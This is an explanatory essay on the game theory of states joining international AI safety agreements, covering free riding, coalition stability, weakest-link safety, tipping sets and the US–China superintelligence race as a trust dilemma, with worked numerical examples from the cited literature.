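# How States' Decisions to Join International AI Safety Agreements Affect One Another

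## What it means for one state's joining to affect another's

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept common limits or duties on developing artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce dangers that no state can keep outside its borders. These dangers range from the use of AI to build weapons to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Whether a state gains by joining depends on the terms and on who else has joined. A government that stops its own laboratories from training the largest models gains little safety if every rival continues. If its rivals have stopped too, stopping may be worthwhile, or it may not, because much of the danger has already gone and a laboratory that kept running would have no competition. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has terms for both possibilities.

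### What a state accepts when it joins

A light agreement might require members to have new models tested for dangerous capabilities before release and to tell one another about serious incidents. Heavier proposals limit compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty that is among the more demanding. Members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that make up training) and would approve and monitor any smaller run above 10^22. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is lower than what developers had already used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced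 Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and members would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

Joining an agreement here means formally accepting its obligations. A state can sign a text without doing so. More than twenty governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of advanced AI in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which created no binding duties. Even a negotiated treaty may never take effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of START II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that never entered into force.

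A state can join an agreement without complying with it. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the convention has no formal inspection process, and defectors exposed the programme. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models joining and complying as separate decisions by two AI powers. Each first decides whether to accept an agreement with a given level of monitoring, then whether to pause its programme or advance in secret.

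A state can also leave an agreement after joining, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects states to want a way out because their estimates of AI's risks and benefits will change quickly, and recommends letting members withdraw from an agreement that caps training compute on four months' notice. In Finke's scenario, no member can switch off another's chips, so a great power's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation.

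Simple models leave out most of this by assuming that every state that joins complies, so that joining and restraining itself are a single choice. That is a strong assumption for AI, where a secret training run might be hard to detect, but it isolates the effect of one state's decision on another's.

### The gain from joining

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, treated joining a "self-restraining coalition" as a choice between two options whose payoffs depend on how many others choose each. Diplomats can consider many possible terms while drafting a treaty, but once the text is settled, each government chooses only whether to join.

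Suppose *k* other states have joined. The gain from joining, g(k), is what a state would get as a member minus what it would get as an outsider, with those *k* states in the agreement either way. If g(k) rises as *k* rises, the states' decisions are strategic complements, meaning that each state that joins makes joining more attractive to the rest. If g(k) falls as *k* rises, they are strategic substitutes. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's 1985 article on competing firms, where one firm's more aggressive behaviour can make its rivals want to behave either more or less aggressively.

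Schelling's examples show how both patterns arise in arrangements people would loosely call cooperation. When whalers agree to ration their catch, each whaler who joins leaves more whales for those who stay out, which makes staying out more tempting. When shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, joining gets cheaper with each new contributor because the cost is split among more of them.

Whether one state's joining makes another more likely to join is a different question from whether the other state is glad that it joined. Heifetz (2012), in *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes*, distinguishes whether a player prefers that the others do more from whether she wants to do more herself when they do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, discusses safety as a good that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one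 state's enjoyment does not use up. A state may then invest too little because it benefits from what others invest, so it can be glad that others joined an agreement and stay out because they did.

An invented example with five identical states has two versions. In both, an outsider's benefit from others' membership is 4 for each state that has joined, and only the payoff to members differs.

| Other states in, k | Payoff outside (both versions) | Payoff inside, substitutes | g(k), substitutes | Payoff inside, complements | g(k), complements |
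|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | -3 | -3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | -1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | -1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | -3 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | -5 | 21 | 5 |

In the substitutes example, the first state to join gains 3 and the second gains 1, but a third would lose 1, so it stays out. Neither member wants to leave, because each would lose 1 by leaving. Game theorists call this a stable coalition, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Small stable coalitions are a familiar result in the economics of climate treaties. The payoffs do not determine which two states join, and states could quarrel over this because each member gets 5 while each outsider gets 8. All five states would be better off if everyone joined, since each would get 11, but any one of them could then get 16 by leaving.

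When states' decisions are complements, no state wants to join first. A lone member loses 3, and a second state that joined it would lose 1. Once two states are in, however, a third gains 1 by joining, the fourth gains 3 and the fifth gains 5. Two is therefore the tipping point, the number of members at which every remaining state gains by joining, and the agreement ends with either no members or all five. Each of the first two members has only one partner, so each would be better off by 1 if it left before the third arrived. For the agreement to grow, both have to stay until then, either because they have committed themselves or because they can see that the others will follow.

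Schelling distinguishes better outcomes that hold by themselves once people reach them from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some device that makes each person's choice depend on everyone else's. Full membership is the first kind of outcome when the five members get 21 each, and the second kind when they get 11 each.

Membership depends on the level of g(k) as well as its slope. If every gain in the substitutes column were 6 higher, all five states would join, although each one that joined would still make the agreement less attractive to the next. If every gain in the complements column were 6 lower, no state would join even if the other four were already in. In practice, g(k) might also fall over one range of k and rise over another.

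Counting members treats states as interchangeable, like the identical players in Schelling's model, but AI powers differ. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, while if both countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years. China's joining would change the prospects of such an agreement far more than the joining of a state with no large AI developer. A state is pivotal if its joining decides whether the agreement achieves its purpose. Whether the pivotal states join may matter much more to other states than the number of members.

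### Two states

Much of the writing on AI concerns two leading powers, whose interaction can be described with four payoffs. Gan writes C for what a state gets if both restrain themselves, T for what it gets by racing while the other restrains itself, R for what it gets if both race, and S for what it gets by restraining itself alone. If joining means only restraining itself, a state's gain from joining is g(0) = S - R when the other stays out and g(1) = C - T when the other joins. Restraint is a complement when C - T exceeds S - R.

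The condition is easier to read with the signs reversed. The temptation, T - C, is what a state gives up by not exploiting a restrained rival. The exposure, R - S, is what it loses by holding back while its rival races. Decisions to restrain are complements when the exposure is larger than the temptation. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states are more likely to cooperate when the gains from exploiting others and the losses from being exploited are both low. His argument concerns how large each quantity is, whereas whether the decisions are complements depends on which is larger.

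In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs run T > C > R > S. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, C > T and R > S, so each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if it does not. An assurance game always involves complements, because the gain from restraint is positive when the other side restrains itself (C - T) and negative when it races (S - R). In a prisoner's dilemma, both differences are negative and either can be larger, so the game does not always involve complements.

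*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses such games to study AI safety risks, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. A single agreement could contain clauses of both types.

Gan's model makes it possible to see what moves a prisoner's dilemma from one sign to the other. The four payoffs are:

- C = (1 - p0)(Y + χZ) - d
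- T = (1 - p1)(Y + Z) - c
- R = (1 - p2)(Y + χZ) - c
- S = (1 - p1)Y - d

Here Y is the value a state places on surviving, leaving strategic control aside, and Z is the extra value of having that control. A state's share of control when neither side has broken away is χ, and p0, p1 and p2 are the chances of catastrophe when no state, one state or both states race. The cost of racing is c and the cost of pausing is d. Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 1/2, p0 = 0.1, p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.4, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, and presents these values as illustrations, not estimates.

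With those values C is 2.5, T is 3.2, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. Restraint costs a state 0.4 if the rival races and 0.7 if the rival holds back, so Gan's prisoner's dilemma is a case of substitutes. Now change only p1, the chance of catastrophe when a single state races, and apply the same formulas:

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer | T | S | S - R | C - T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.60 | -0.40 | -0.70 | Prisoner's dilemma, substitutes |
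| 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.50 | -0.50 | -0.20 | Prisoner's dilemma, complements |
| 0.35 | 2.45 | 0.45 | -0.55 | +0.05 | Assurance game, complements |

When the two states would share control equally, the costs cancel, and (C - T) - (S - R) equals (Y + Z/2)(2p1 - p0 - p2). The sign depends on whether the first racer adds more danger than the second. If one racer brings most of the danger, a state that holds back alone protects itself very little, and its restraint becomes valuable when the rival also holds back. If the danger comes mainly from two programmes racing each other, the first state to stop removes most of it and leaves less for the second to remove.

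Even when racing is the better choice in any case, the sign matters because agreements usually come with inducements, and the sign determines what an inducement does. Suppose an outside reward adds 0.45 to a state's payoff whenever it restrains itself. In Gan's original example, stopping lowers a state's payoff by 0.4 if its rival is racing and by 0.7 if its rival has stopped, so the reward is enough to make one state stop but not both. With p1 at 0.30, the same reward makes restraint worthwhile only if the other state also restrains itself, so the two may both race or both stop. Schelling noticed the corresponding pattern among many players. When the advantage of staying out shrinks as the coalition grows, the inducement needed to bring in the next member also shrinks.

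Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that the sign can determine whether cooperation survives. In their model, players meet at random in a large population and see a few of each partner's past actions, and a small number of players follow fixed strategies. Under their assumptions, universal defection is the only outcome that lasts if defecting pays more against a cooperator than against a defector, which is the case of substitutes. If defecting pays more against a defector, cooperation can last, provided that players see at least two past actions. The result does not transfer directly to two nuclear powers, which have watched each other for decades and are not strangers meeting at random. But it shows that two prisoner's dilemmas with the same ranking of outcomes can offer very different prospects for cooperation.

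The terms of an agreement can also make states' decisions to join complements even when their decisions to exercise restraint are substitutes. In Gan's model, the agreement takes effect only if both states accept. If either refuses, both stay in the race, so accepting gains a state nothing when the other refuses. If both accept and comply, each gets about 1.64 after paying for monitoring at the start of the pause, compared with 1.0 in the race. Each state therefore has more reason to accept if the other does, although restraint is a substitute in the same example. This result holds only if monitoring deters secret advances. Otherwise, the temptation of 0.7 returns as soon as both have signed.

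The interaction can also differ between the two states, so each could judge its own incentives correctly and misjudge the other's. Gan also considers a contested race in which the leader would hold 60 per cent of strategic control and the follower 40. With the other original numbers unchanged, restraint leaves the leader 0.64 worse off than racing would if the follower races, and 0.34 worse off if the follower holds back, so for the leader restraint is a complement. For the follower the corresponding losses are 0.16 and 1.06, which makes restraint strongly a substitute. The leader has more to lose than the follower by holding back while its rival races, and less to gain by racing while its rival holds back.

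Differences in how much states gain from joining may matter as much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, treats entry into a treaty as another round of the game with unequal starting points. A leader would not join if it were confident enough of winning the race and sufficiently unworried about catastrophe. But on the paper's assumptions, even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, and a laggard could offer concessions to persuade it.

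There are four main views of these decisions in the debate on AI agreements. On the free-riding view, the gain from joining, g(k), falls as more states join, because outsiders enjoy the safety that members supply without contributing to it. On the assurance view, the gain rises with membership and turns positive once enough of the right states have joined. Scher and colleagues reason partly in this way when they expect an agreement led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. On the racing view, the gain for the leading powers stays below zero whatever others do, so it matters little whether it rises or falls with membership. On the club view, members can raise the gain themselves by denying outsiders something they want, as in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), where signatories would restrict non-signatories' access to high-end chips and could receive technical help.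 The four views differ largely in their judgements about the world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states choosing between racing and pausing, highlights the gap in capabilities between rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from a superintelligence nobody controls, and uncertainty about the technology. Two practical questions bear on all of these views: how burdensome it is to check that others comply, and how far a few firms' control of compute lets members exclude outsiders.

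## The view that members invite free riding

An agreement that made an AI catastrophe less likely would protect every state, including those that refused to join. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population across many regions, and existential when humanity could never recover from it. No treaty could confine harm on that scale to non-members. But only members would bear the burden of prevention. Their companies would give up products, their armed forces would give up capabilities and their governments would pay for inspectors. A government that expects others to restrain themselves can therefore keep its own laboratories running and still enjoy much of the safety.

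Outsiders might also gain the talent and capital that members turn away. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with lighter rules. Suppose that six states each host AI investment worth 10, and that when a state joins an agreement, its investment moves to the remaining outsiders, who split it equally. After one state has joined, each of the other five has gained 2. After five have joined, the last outsider has gained 50 in total. The more states have already joined, the more the next state gives up by joining, so the decisions could be strategic substitutes even if every new member reduced the danger by the same amount.

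### What members can withhold

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good because every state benefits from it and one state's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Many of the resources needed to lower that risk are not public goods. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, chips, research funds and specialised staff are scarce, and those who control them can refuse to share. Safety research is harder to classify. Patents or secrecy can hold a technique back for a while, but researchers in the field have usually published openly, so the knowledge tends to spread. Governments may want to slow that spread, because work that makes a system more reliable or easier to interpret can also make it more capable. Members can therefore withhold some resources from outsiders, but they cannot exclude them from the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe.

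How tempted states are to free ride also depends on how their efforts combine. If one state's breakthrough in proving that AI systems behave as intended would serve everyone, a second state has little reason to pay for the same work. States are also tempted to free ride when safety depends on the sum of their efforts. But if one careless developer anywhere could cause a disaster, a state's own care achieves little unless all the others are careful too, so their decisions look more like complements.

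### Why at most three states join

In the early 1990s, economists studying environmental treaties worked out how free riding limits membership. Their standard result is that, without extra incentives, usually only two or three countries join. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and trace this result to Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and to Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

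There are *n* identical states. Each chooses an effort *q*, which here could mean how far it holds back its AI programme. Every state gains *b* for each unit of total effort *Q*, whoever supplies it, and loses *cq*²/2 from its own effort. Its payoff is therefore *bQ* − *cq*²/2.

An outsider considers only its own benefit. It raises its effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings, which happens at *q* = *b*/*c*. Members maximise their joint payoff. If there are *k* of them, a unit of effort by any one brings the group *kb*, so each member's effort is *kb*/*c*. Total effort is then (*k*² + *n* − *k*)*b*/*c*, and the payoffs, in units of *b*²/*c*, are:

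- for a member, *n* − *k* + *k*²/2
- for an outsider, *n* − *k* + *k*² − 1/2

A member that leaves a coalition of *k* members becomes an outsider facing a coalition of *k* − 1. The member does at least as well by staying only if *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0. The left-hand side equals (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), so the condition fails for every coalition of more than three members.

When a state becomes the *k*th member, it raises its own effort by *k* − 1 units of *b*/*c*. The other *k* − 1 members each add one unit, because they now have one more partner's benefit to consider. The newcomer gains from all of this effort but pays for its own share:

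| Members already in | Benefit from extra effort | Extra cost to the newcomer | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | -1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | -4 |

Each added unit of effort brings the same benefit, while the cost rises with the square of the effort. A state gains nothing by joining alone, since a coalition of one behaves like an outsider. The third state is indifferent between joining and staying out, so even a small membership fee would leave only two members.

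The limit does not depend on *b* or *c*. A graver danger makes joining more valuable, but it makes benefiting from the others' efforts from outside more valuable in the same proportion. Patience does not raise the limit either, because states that care more about the future place a higher value on both membership and free riding. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, extends the calculation to states that interact indefinitely and invest in clean technology, and still finds a maximum of three if the agreement covers both emissions and investment.

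With ten states, the loss is large. If none cooperates, each receives 9.5. If three join, each of them receives 11.5 and each outsider 15.5. If all ten joined, each would receive 50, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine kept cooperating. Barrett also found, in two models, that an agreement improves little on what states would do without one when many countries share the resource. One of the models is a repeated game in which states can renegotiate after a violation.

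Harstad found an exception in treaties that limit emissions but let each member decide how much to invest in clean technology. If an expected member stays out, the others may sign for only one period while they wait for it to return. Members invest less under a short agreement because a state with better technology expects its partners to demand deeper cuts from it in the next round. The lower investment hurts the absent state, which gives it more reason to join, so much larger coalitions can hold. The effect disappears if the length of the agreement is fixed in advance. An AI treaty that capped training runs but let each government decide how much to spend on safety research would have a similar gap, but it would discourage free riding in this way only if states expected better safety research to bring them heavier obligations later.

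### Large agreements that ask little

Many real treaties have far more than three members. Harstad puts the average membership of environmental agreements at 25 countries, and notes that economists have called the contrast with theory the "Paradox of International Agreements". Barrett's explanation is that agreements attract many members mainly when they achieve little beyond what states would have done anyway. If he is right, broad membership is weak evidence that states have overcome free riding.

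The ten-state example shows the trade-off when members cooperate only partly. Suppose each member gives its partners' benefits a weight *f* between 0 and 1 when it chooses its effort. The same steps as before show that the *k*th state does not lose by joining as long as *f*(*k* − 1) is at most 2. Full cooperation, with *f* = 1, again gives three members. With *f* = 1/2 there can be five, and with *f* = 2/9 all ten will join. But in all three cases, each member's effort is three times what it would be alone.

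If ten states each triple their effort, they supply 30 units in total, out of the 100 they would supply by cooperating fully. If only three cooperate fully and seven stay out, the ten supply 16, so the modest agreement does more good than the ambitious one that only three states would join. With a hundred states, though, tripling every state's effort supplies 300 units out of a possible 10,000. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also finds that coalitions can be large when members cooperate only partially.

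For AI, this suggests that many states might accept testing and incident reporting, which careful developers would do anyway, while few would accept a halt to frontier training. Tripling an otherwise small effort could still be worthwhile, but it would be a poor substitute for a halt if any state could create the danger by training a sufficiently capable system.

### Unequal states and side payments

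Identical states cannot solve the free-riding problem by paying one another. Ten members have 500 units to share, but each would need 81.5 to stay, or 815 in all. Side payments help when states differ, because those that value safety most can compensate others for restraining themselves.

The same model shows how different members must be. Suppose each state has its own *b*, and members can divide their joint payoff as they like. They can pay everyone enough to stay if the squares of their shares of the coalition's total *b* add up to at least (*k* − 2)/(2*k* − 3). Four members with equal shares fail because their sum is 0.25 and they need 0.40. Ten members succeed if one has 70 per cent of the total and the others divide the rest equally, since their sum is 0.50 and they need about 0.47. One state with a very large stake could therefore hold a broad agreement together by paying the others.

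Simulations in which nations differ in less regular ways give mixed results. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, studied whether space-faring nations would equip satellites to leave orbit at the end of their working lives. They used recent launch records to set how much each of twelve nations had at stake, and included transfers that gave every member at least what it would get by leaving. Of 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable. The stable coalition that removed the most satellites consisted of the three nations with the most launches and the three with the fewest. It achieved 46 per cent of what full cooperation would have.

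*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) reports on a climate model with twelve world regions. Without transfers, no coalition open to all was stable. China, for example, could cut emissions cheaply and so would have made many of the cuts, but it would have gained little. With transfers, the best of six schemes produced a stable coalition of the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters, which achieved about 36 per cent of the welfare gain from full cooperation. That scheme shared the surplus in proportion to current emissions, which favoured large emitters. Schemes that favoured poorer or more populous regions produced smaller gains.

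Differences between states can also produce a large agreement made up mostly of states that can do little about the problem. Grabisch and colleagues cite Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), in which large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that contributed little. An AI treaty could similarly attract dozens of countries that have no advanced AI developers, and do little to reduce the danger.

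Side payments would be harder to arrange between AI rivals than between polluters. Finus notes that these payments can be cash, technology or concessions on other issues. But a payment large enough to persuade a rival to stop its AI programme might also strengthen its armed forces, and technology transfers could help it resume the race later. So even the state with the most to gain from the agreement might be unwilling to pay.

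### When the danger grows

*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) finds, in a climate model, that states cooperate less as a catastrophe comes closer. The model divides the world into twelve regions, each of which earns more by emitting more and loses more as the temperature rises. Regions in the coalition choose emissions that maximise their joint payoff, share that payoff according to what each contributes, and receive a small bonus from closer trade and technology links. Above 2°C of warming, there is a chance each year of a tipping event that doubles climate damage, and the chance rises with the temperature.

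The coalition includes every region in the first few years, then shrinks as the world warms. India leaves in about 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and a tipping event becomes possible. The group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event, which occurs in 2060 in the simulation. In the main version of the model, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other rich regions stay throughout.

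The threat of tipping gives every region a reason to cut emissions. Members cut further than an outsider would because they also count one another's losses. An outsider avoids these extra cuts and still benefits from the lower risk. In the simulation, the extra emissions from regions that stay out outweigh the cuts prompted by the threat, so total emissions are higher than they would be without it.

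Cai and colleagues found this last step numerically. Their proof that the gap between members' and outsiders' emissions widens with temperature covers only identical regions, after tipping and without the bonus for members. They also prove that the threat of tipping alone makes a coalition of the whole world cut its emissions, so the danger does encourage restraint while members stay. The coalition still shrank under other assumptions about benefits and damage, although when damage rose more steeply, the European Union left for a time and later returned. When the additional damage from tipping was 50 per cent larger, emissions fell further at first, but some regions then left sooner. The coalition stayed larger when members shared the gains according to contribution than when there were no transfers, especially near the threshold. The model compares which coalitions would be stable at each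 temperature and leaves out the bargaining by which states would enter or leave.

For AI, the mechanism depends on members tightening their restraint as the danger grows. A treaty might, for example, lower its limit on training compute each time researchers found ways to get more capability from the same chips. A state with a modest AI industry would then give up more and more by staying in, while its leaving would add little to the danger. It could behave much as India does in the simulation.

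A single frontier state might train a dangerous system by itself, whereas one region's emissions cause only part of the warming that everyone suffers. If that state left the agreement and continued development, it would bring back much of the risk that the agreement had removed, and it would face that risk too. It could also gain a strategic lead by leaving, an incentive that no region has in the climate model. The tipping result is therefore a reason to expect some secondary AI states to leave, but a much weaker basis for predicting what the leading states would do.

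### Where the argument is weaker for AI

In the standard model, the gain from joining changes with membership because each new member increases the effort required of all the others. Many AI proposals instead set a fixed limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, that doesn't depend on the number of members. If a member must exert *x* times the effort it would choose alone, joining lowers its payoff by (*x* − 1)²/2 in the units used earlier, however many others have joined. States would still want to free ride, but their decisions would be neither substitutes nor complements.

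Whether states' decisions to join are substitutes then depends on how the danger and the profits of staying out change with membership. The danger may give a state more reason to join as others do. Suppose each active AI programme has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that stops its own programme raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 6 percentage points if five others are running, and by 10 if none are. Restraint by others makes its own restraint more valuable, even though safety is still a public good. In this example, decisions to join could be substitutes only if outsiders gained enough from displaced talent and capital to outweigh this effect.

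The model also assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating after one of them leaves. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves gets 81.5 because the other nine continue to work hard. If its departure ended the agreement, it would get 9.5 and would prefer the 50 it gets as a member. If it expected further departures until only three members remained, it would get 15.5 and would also stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe earlier work on both possibilities. Some theorists assumed that any departure would destroy the agreement, while others assumed that states consider the departures that might follow their own.

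A threat to dissolve the agreement is hard to believe when the remaining states would do better to keep it. Here, the nine remaining states would each receive 41.5 by continuing and only 9.5 by giving up. Minimum-participation clauses, which delay a treaty until enough states have joined, can deter states from staying out at the start. The risk of losing its rivals' restraint may deter a pivotal AI power even without such a clause. If it resumed frontier training, its rivals might find that their own restraint no longer made them much safer, and they would have good reason to abandon it. This protects the agreement only if the pivotal state prefers mutual restraint to an open race.

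Finally, a limit of three members is less discouraging if few states could build the dangerous systems. If only three could, all of them can join and cooperate fully in the model. If only two could, both strictly gain by joining. These results assume identical states, however, and the main AI powers differ. Blomquist and colleagues also consider that leading states might form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members benefit enough from a public good to supply it whether or not others help. They add that powers acting separately could still drive one another to race.

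Free riding is most plausible among states that have enough skilled people, electricity and chips to attract the laboratories that members turn away, but whose industries are too small for their absence to make the agreement fail. States with no laboratories give up little by joining. The leading powers would give up a great deal, but if one of them stayed out, the agreement might not provide much safety for it to benefit from.

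## The view that joining spreads once enough states have joined

If one uncontrolled AI system could harm people everywhere, an agreement that leaves out even one capable developer may provide little safety. Each state that joins would then make restraint more worthwhile for the rest. On this view, an agreement is hard to start but easy to complete once enough of the right states have joined.

### Safety that depends on the least careful state

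Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link public good. Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the term in 1983, imagined a round island where each inhabitant owns a wedge of land and builds the stretch of sea wall in front of it. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how safe everyone is, including the person who built it. Each inhabitant therefore has reason to build as high as the lowest stretch built by the others, but no higher.

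Suppose each state chooses a level of restraint, and everyone's safety equals the lowest level chosen. Each state gains *b* from a unit of safety and loses *c*, which is less than *b*, from a unit of its own restraint. A state then gains *b* − *c* from each unit of restraint it adds until it matches the least restrained of the other states, and loses *c* on each unit beyond that. Any level that all the states share is therefore stable, including no restraint at all.

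Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety to disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one country can spread to others. They infer that basic safety measures and monitoring should reach every jurisdiction where developers build or deploy AI. Scher and colleagues likewise hold that a halt works only if it covers all countries, since less cautious countries would otherwise continue towards superintelligence.

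AI fits the description more closely the more dangerous each programme is, because the benefit of one state stopping then depends more on whether others have stopped too. If each programme has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a state that stops its own raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by less than 2 percentage points when five others are running and by 50 points when none are. In the earlier example, where each programme's chance was 10 per cent, the increases were about 6 and 10 points.

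This also makes cooperation fragile. Suppose ten states could each cause the catastrophe, and each thinks every other state is 95 per cent likely to hold back. The chance that all nine others hold back is only 63 per cent. A state might reasonably refuse to make a large sacrifice at those odds, even though it trusts each of the others individually.

### The superintelligence race as a trust dilemma

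In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the assurance view to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended such a programme in 2024. Katzke and Futerman take two premises from the case for racing and ask what else follows from them.

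One premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to undermine rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first. They race because they fear coming second, not because they want to dominate.

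If both premises hold, a race is dangerous even for the state in the lead. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force. If the leader secures its project well, such an attack becomes more likely, but otherwise the rival can steal the work and keep pace. The leader could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. It could also rely on rivals believing that they might still win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk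 of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The state might also lose control of the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the premise of a decisive military advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. The sudden leap that produces the advantage would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and competition would draw resources away from that work. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which could end liberal democracy there.

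Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first. If the row player's number comes first, as is usual, holding back is better whatever the rival does, which doesn't match the game described in the text.) Holding back instead of racing therefore changes a state's payoff by −1 if its rival races and by +8 if its rival holds back, so the decisions are strong complements.

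With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman claim that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The threshold rises quickly as mutual restraint becomes less attractive. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

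Another example in the same paper implies a much more demanding standard. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States abstains. The United States considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, so it builds. With a 10 per cent risk of losing control, it would abstain only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. Including the risks of war and of concentrated power, which the example leaves out, would lower that threshold. The case for an easy agreement therefore depends on how large those risks are, which the paper doesn't estimate.

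Whether the situation is a trust dilemma depends on how a state would fare if it raced while its rival held back. A state racing alone would be under less pressure to neglect control of its AI and would have more time to be careful, but it would still face the threat of attack and the danger to its own democracy. A government that trusted itself with great power and thought an attack unlikely might still prefer to race alone, in which case promises of restraint would not be enough. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh stakes as high as a state's survival, so they rely on checks that would reveal a violation and lead the other side to resume the race.

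### The states that could tip the rest

With more than two states, the assurance view also needs an account of which states join first. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, Heal and Kunreuther (2012) look for a tipping set, the smallest group of states whose joining would lead all the others to join. In *Interdependent Security* (2004), they had earlier studied such groups in problems where each party's risk depends on how well the others protect themselves.

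In the simplest example, each of ten states gets 0.5 by staying out of a treaty, while a member gets 1 for every other member. No state wants to be the only member, but once any one joins, all the rest gain by following. Any one of the ten states can therefore be the tipping set.

In Heal and Kunreuther's second example, the states get different payoffs from staying out. State 1 gets 0.91 outside, state 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to state 10, which gets 9.1. If state 10 joins, state 1 follows because it can then get 1 as a member. State 2 can then get 2, which beats 1.82, and the process continues until state 9 joins. No other state can bring in all the rest, because state 10 gets at most 9 as a member and would rather stay out. Heal and Kunreuther describe full membership as stable, but with these numbers it falls just short, since state 10 would leave and the others would then leave in turn.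 A small payment would keep state 10 in, and the other nine, who together gain about 40 from the treaty, could easily afford it.

Heal and Kunreuther show that a treaty has a tipping set if joining becomes cheaper as membership grows, staying out has a cost that does not fall as others join, and that cost eventually exceeds the cost of joining for every state still outside. Unleaded petrol shows how one country can lower the cost for others. The United States switched first and paid to find a substitute for lead and redesign engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to adapt to keep selling there, so when their own countries switched, little remained except converting the refineries.

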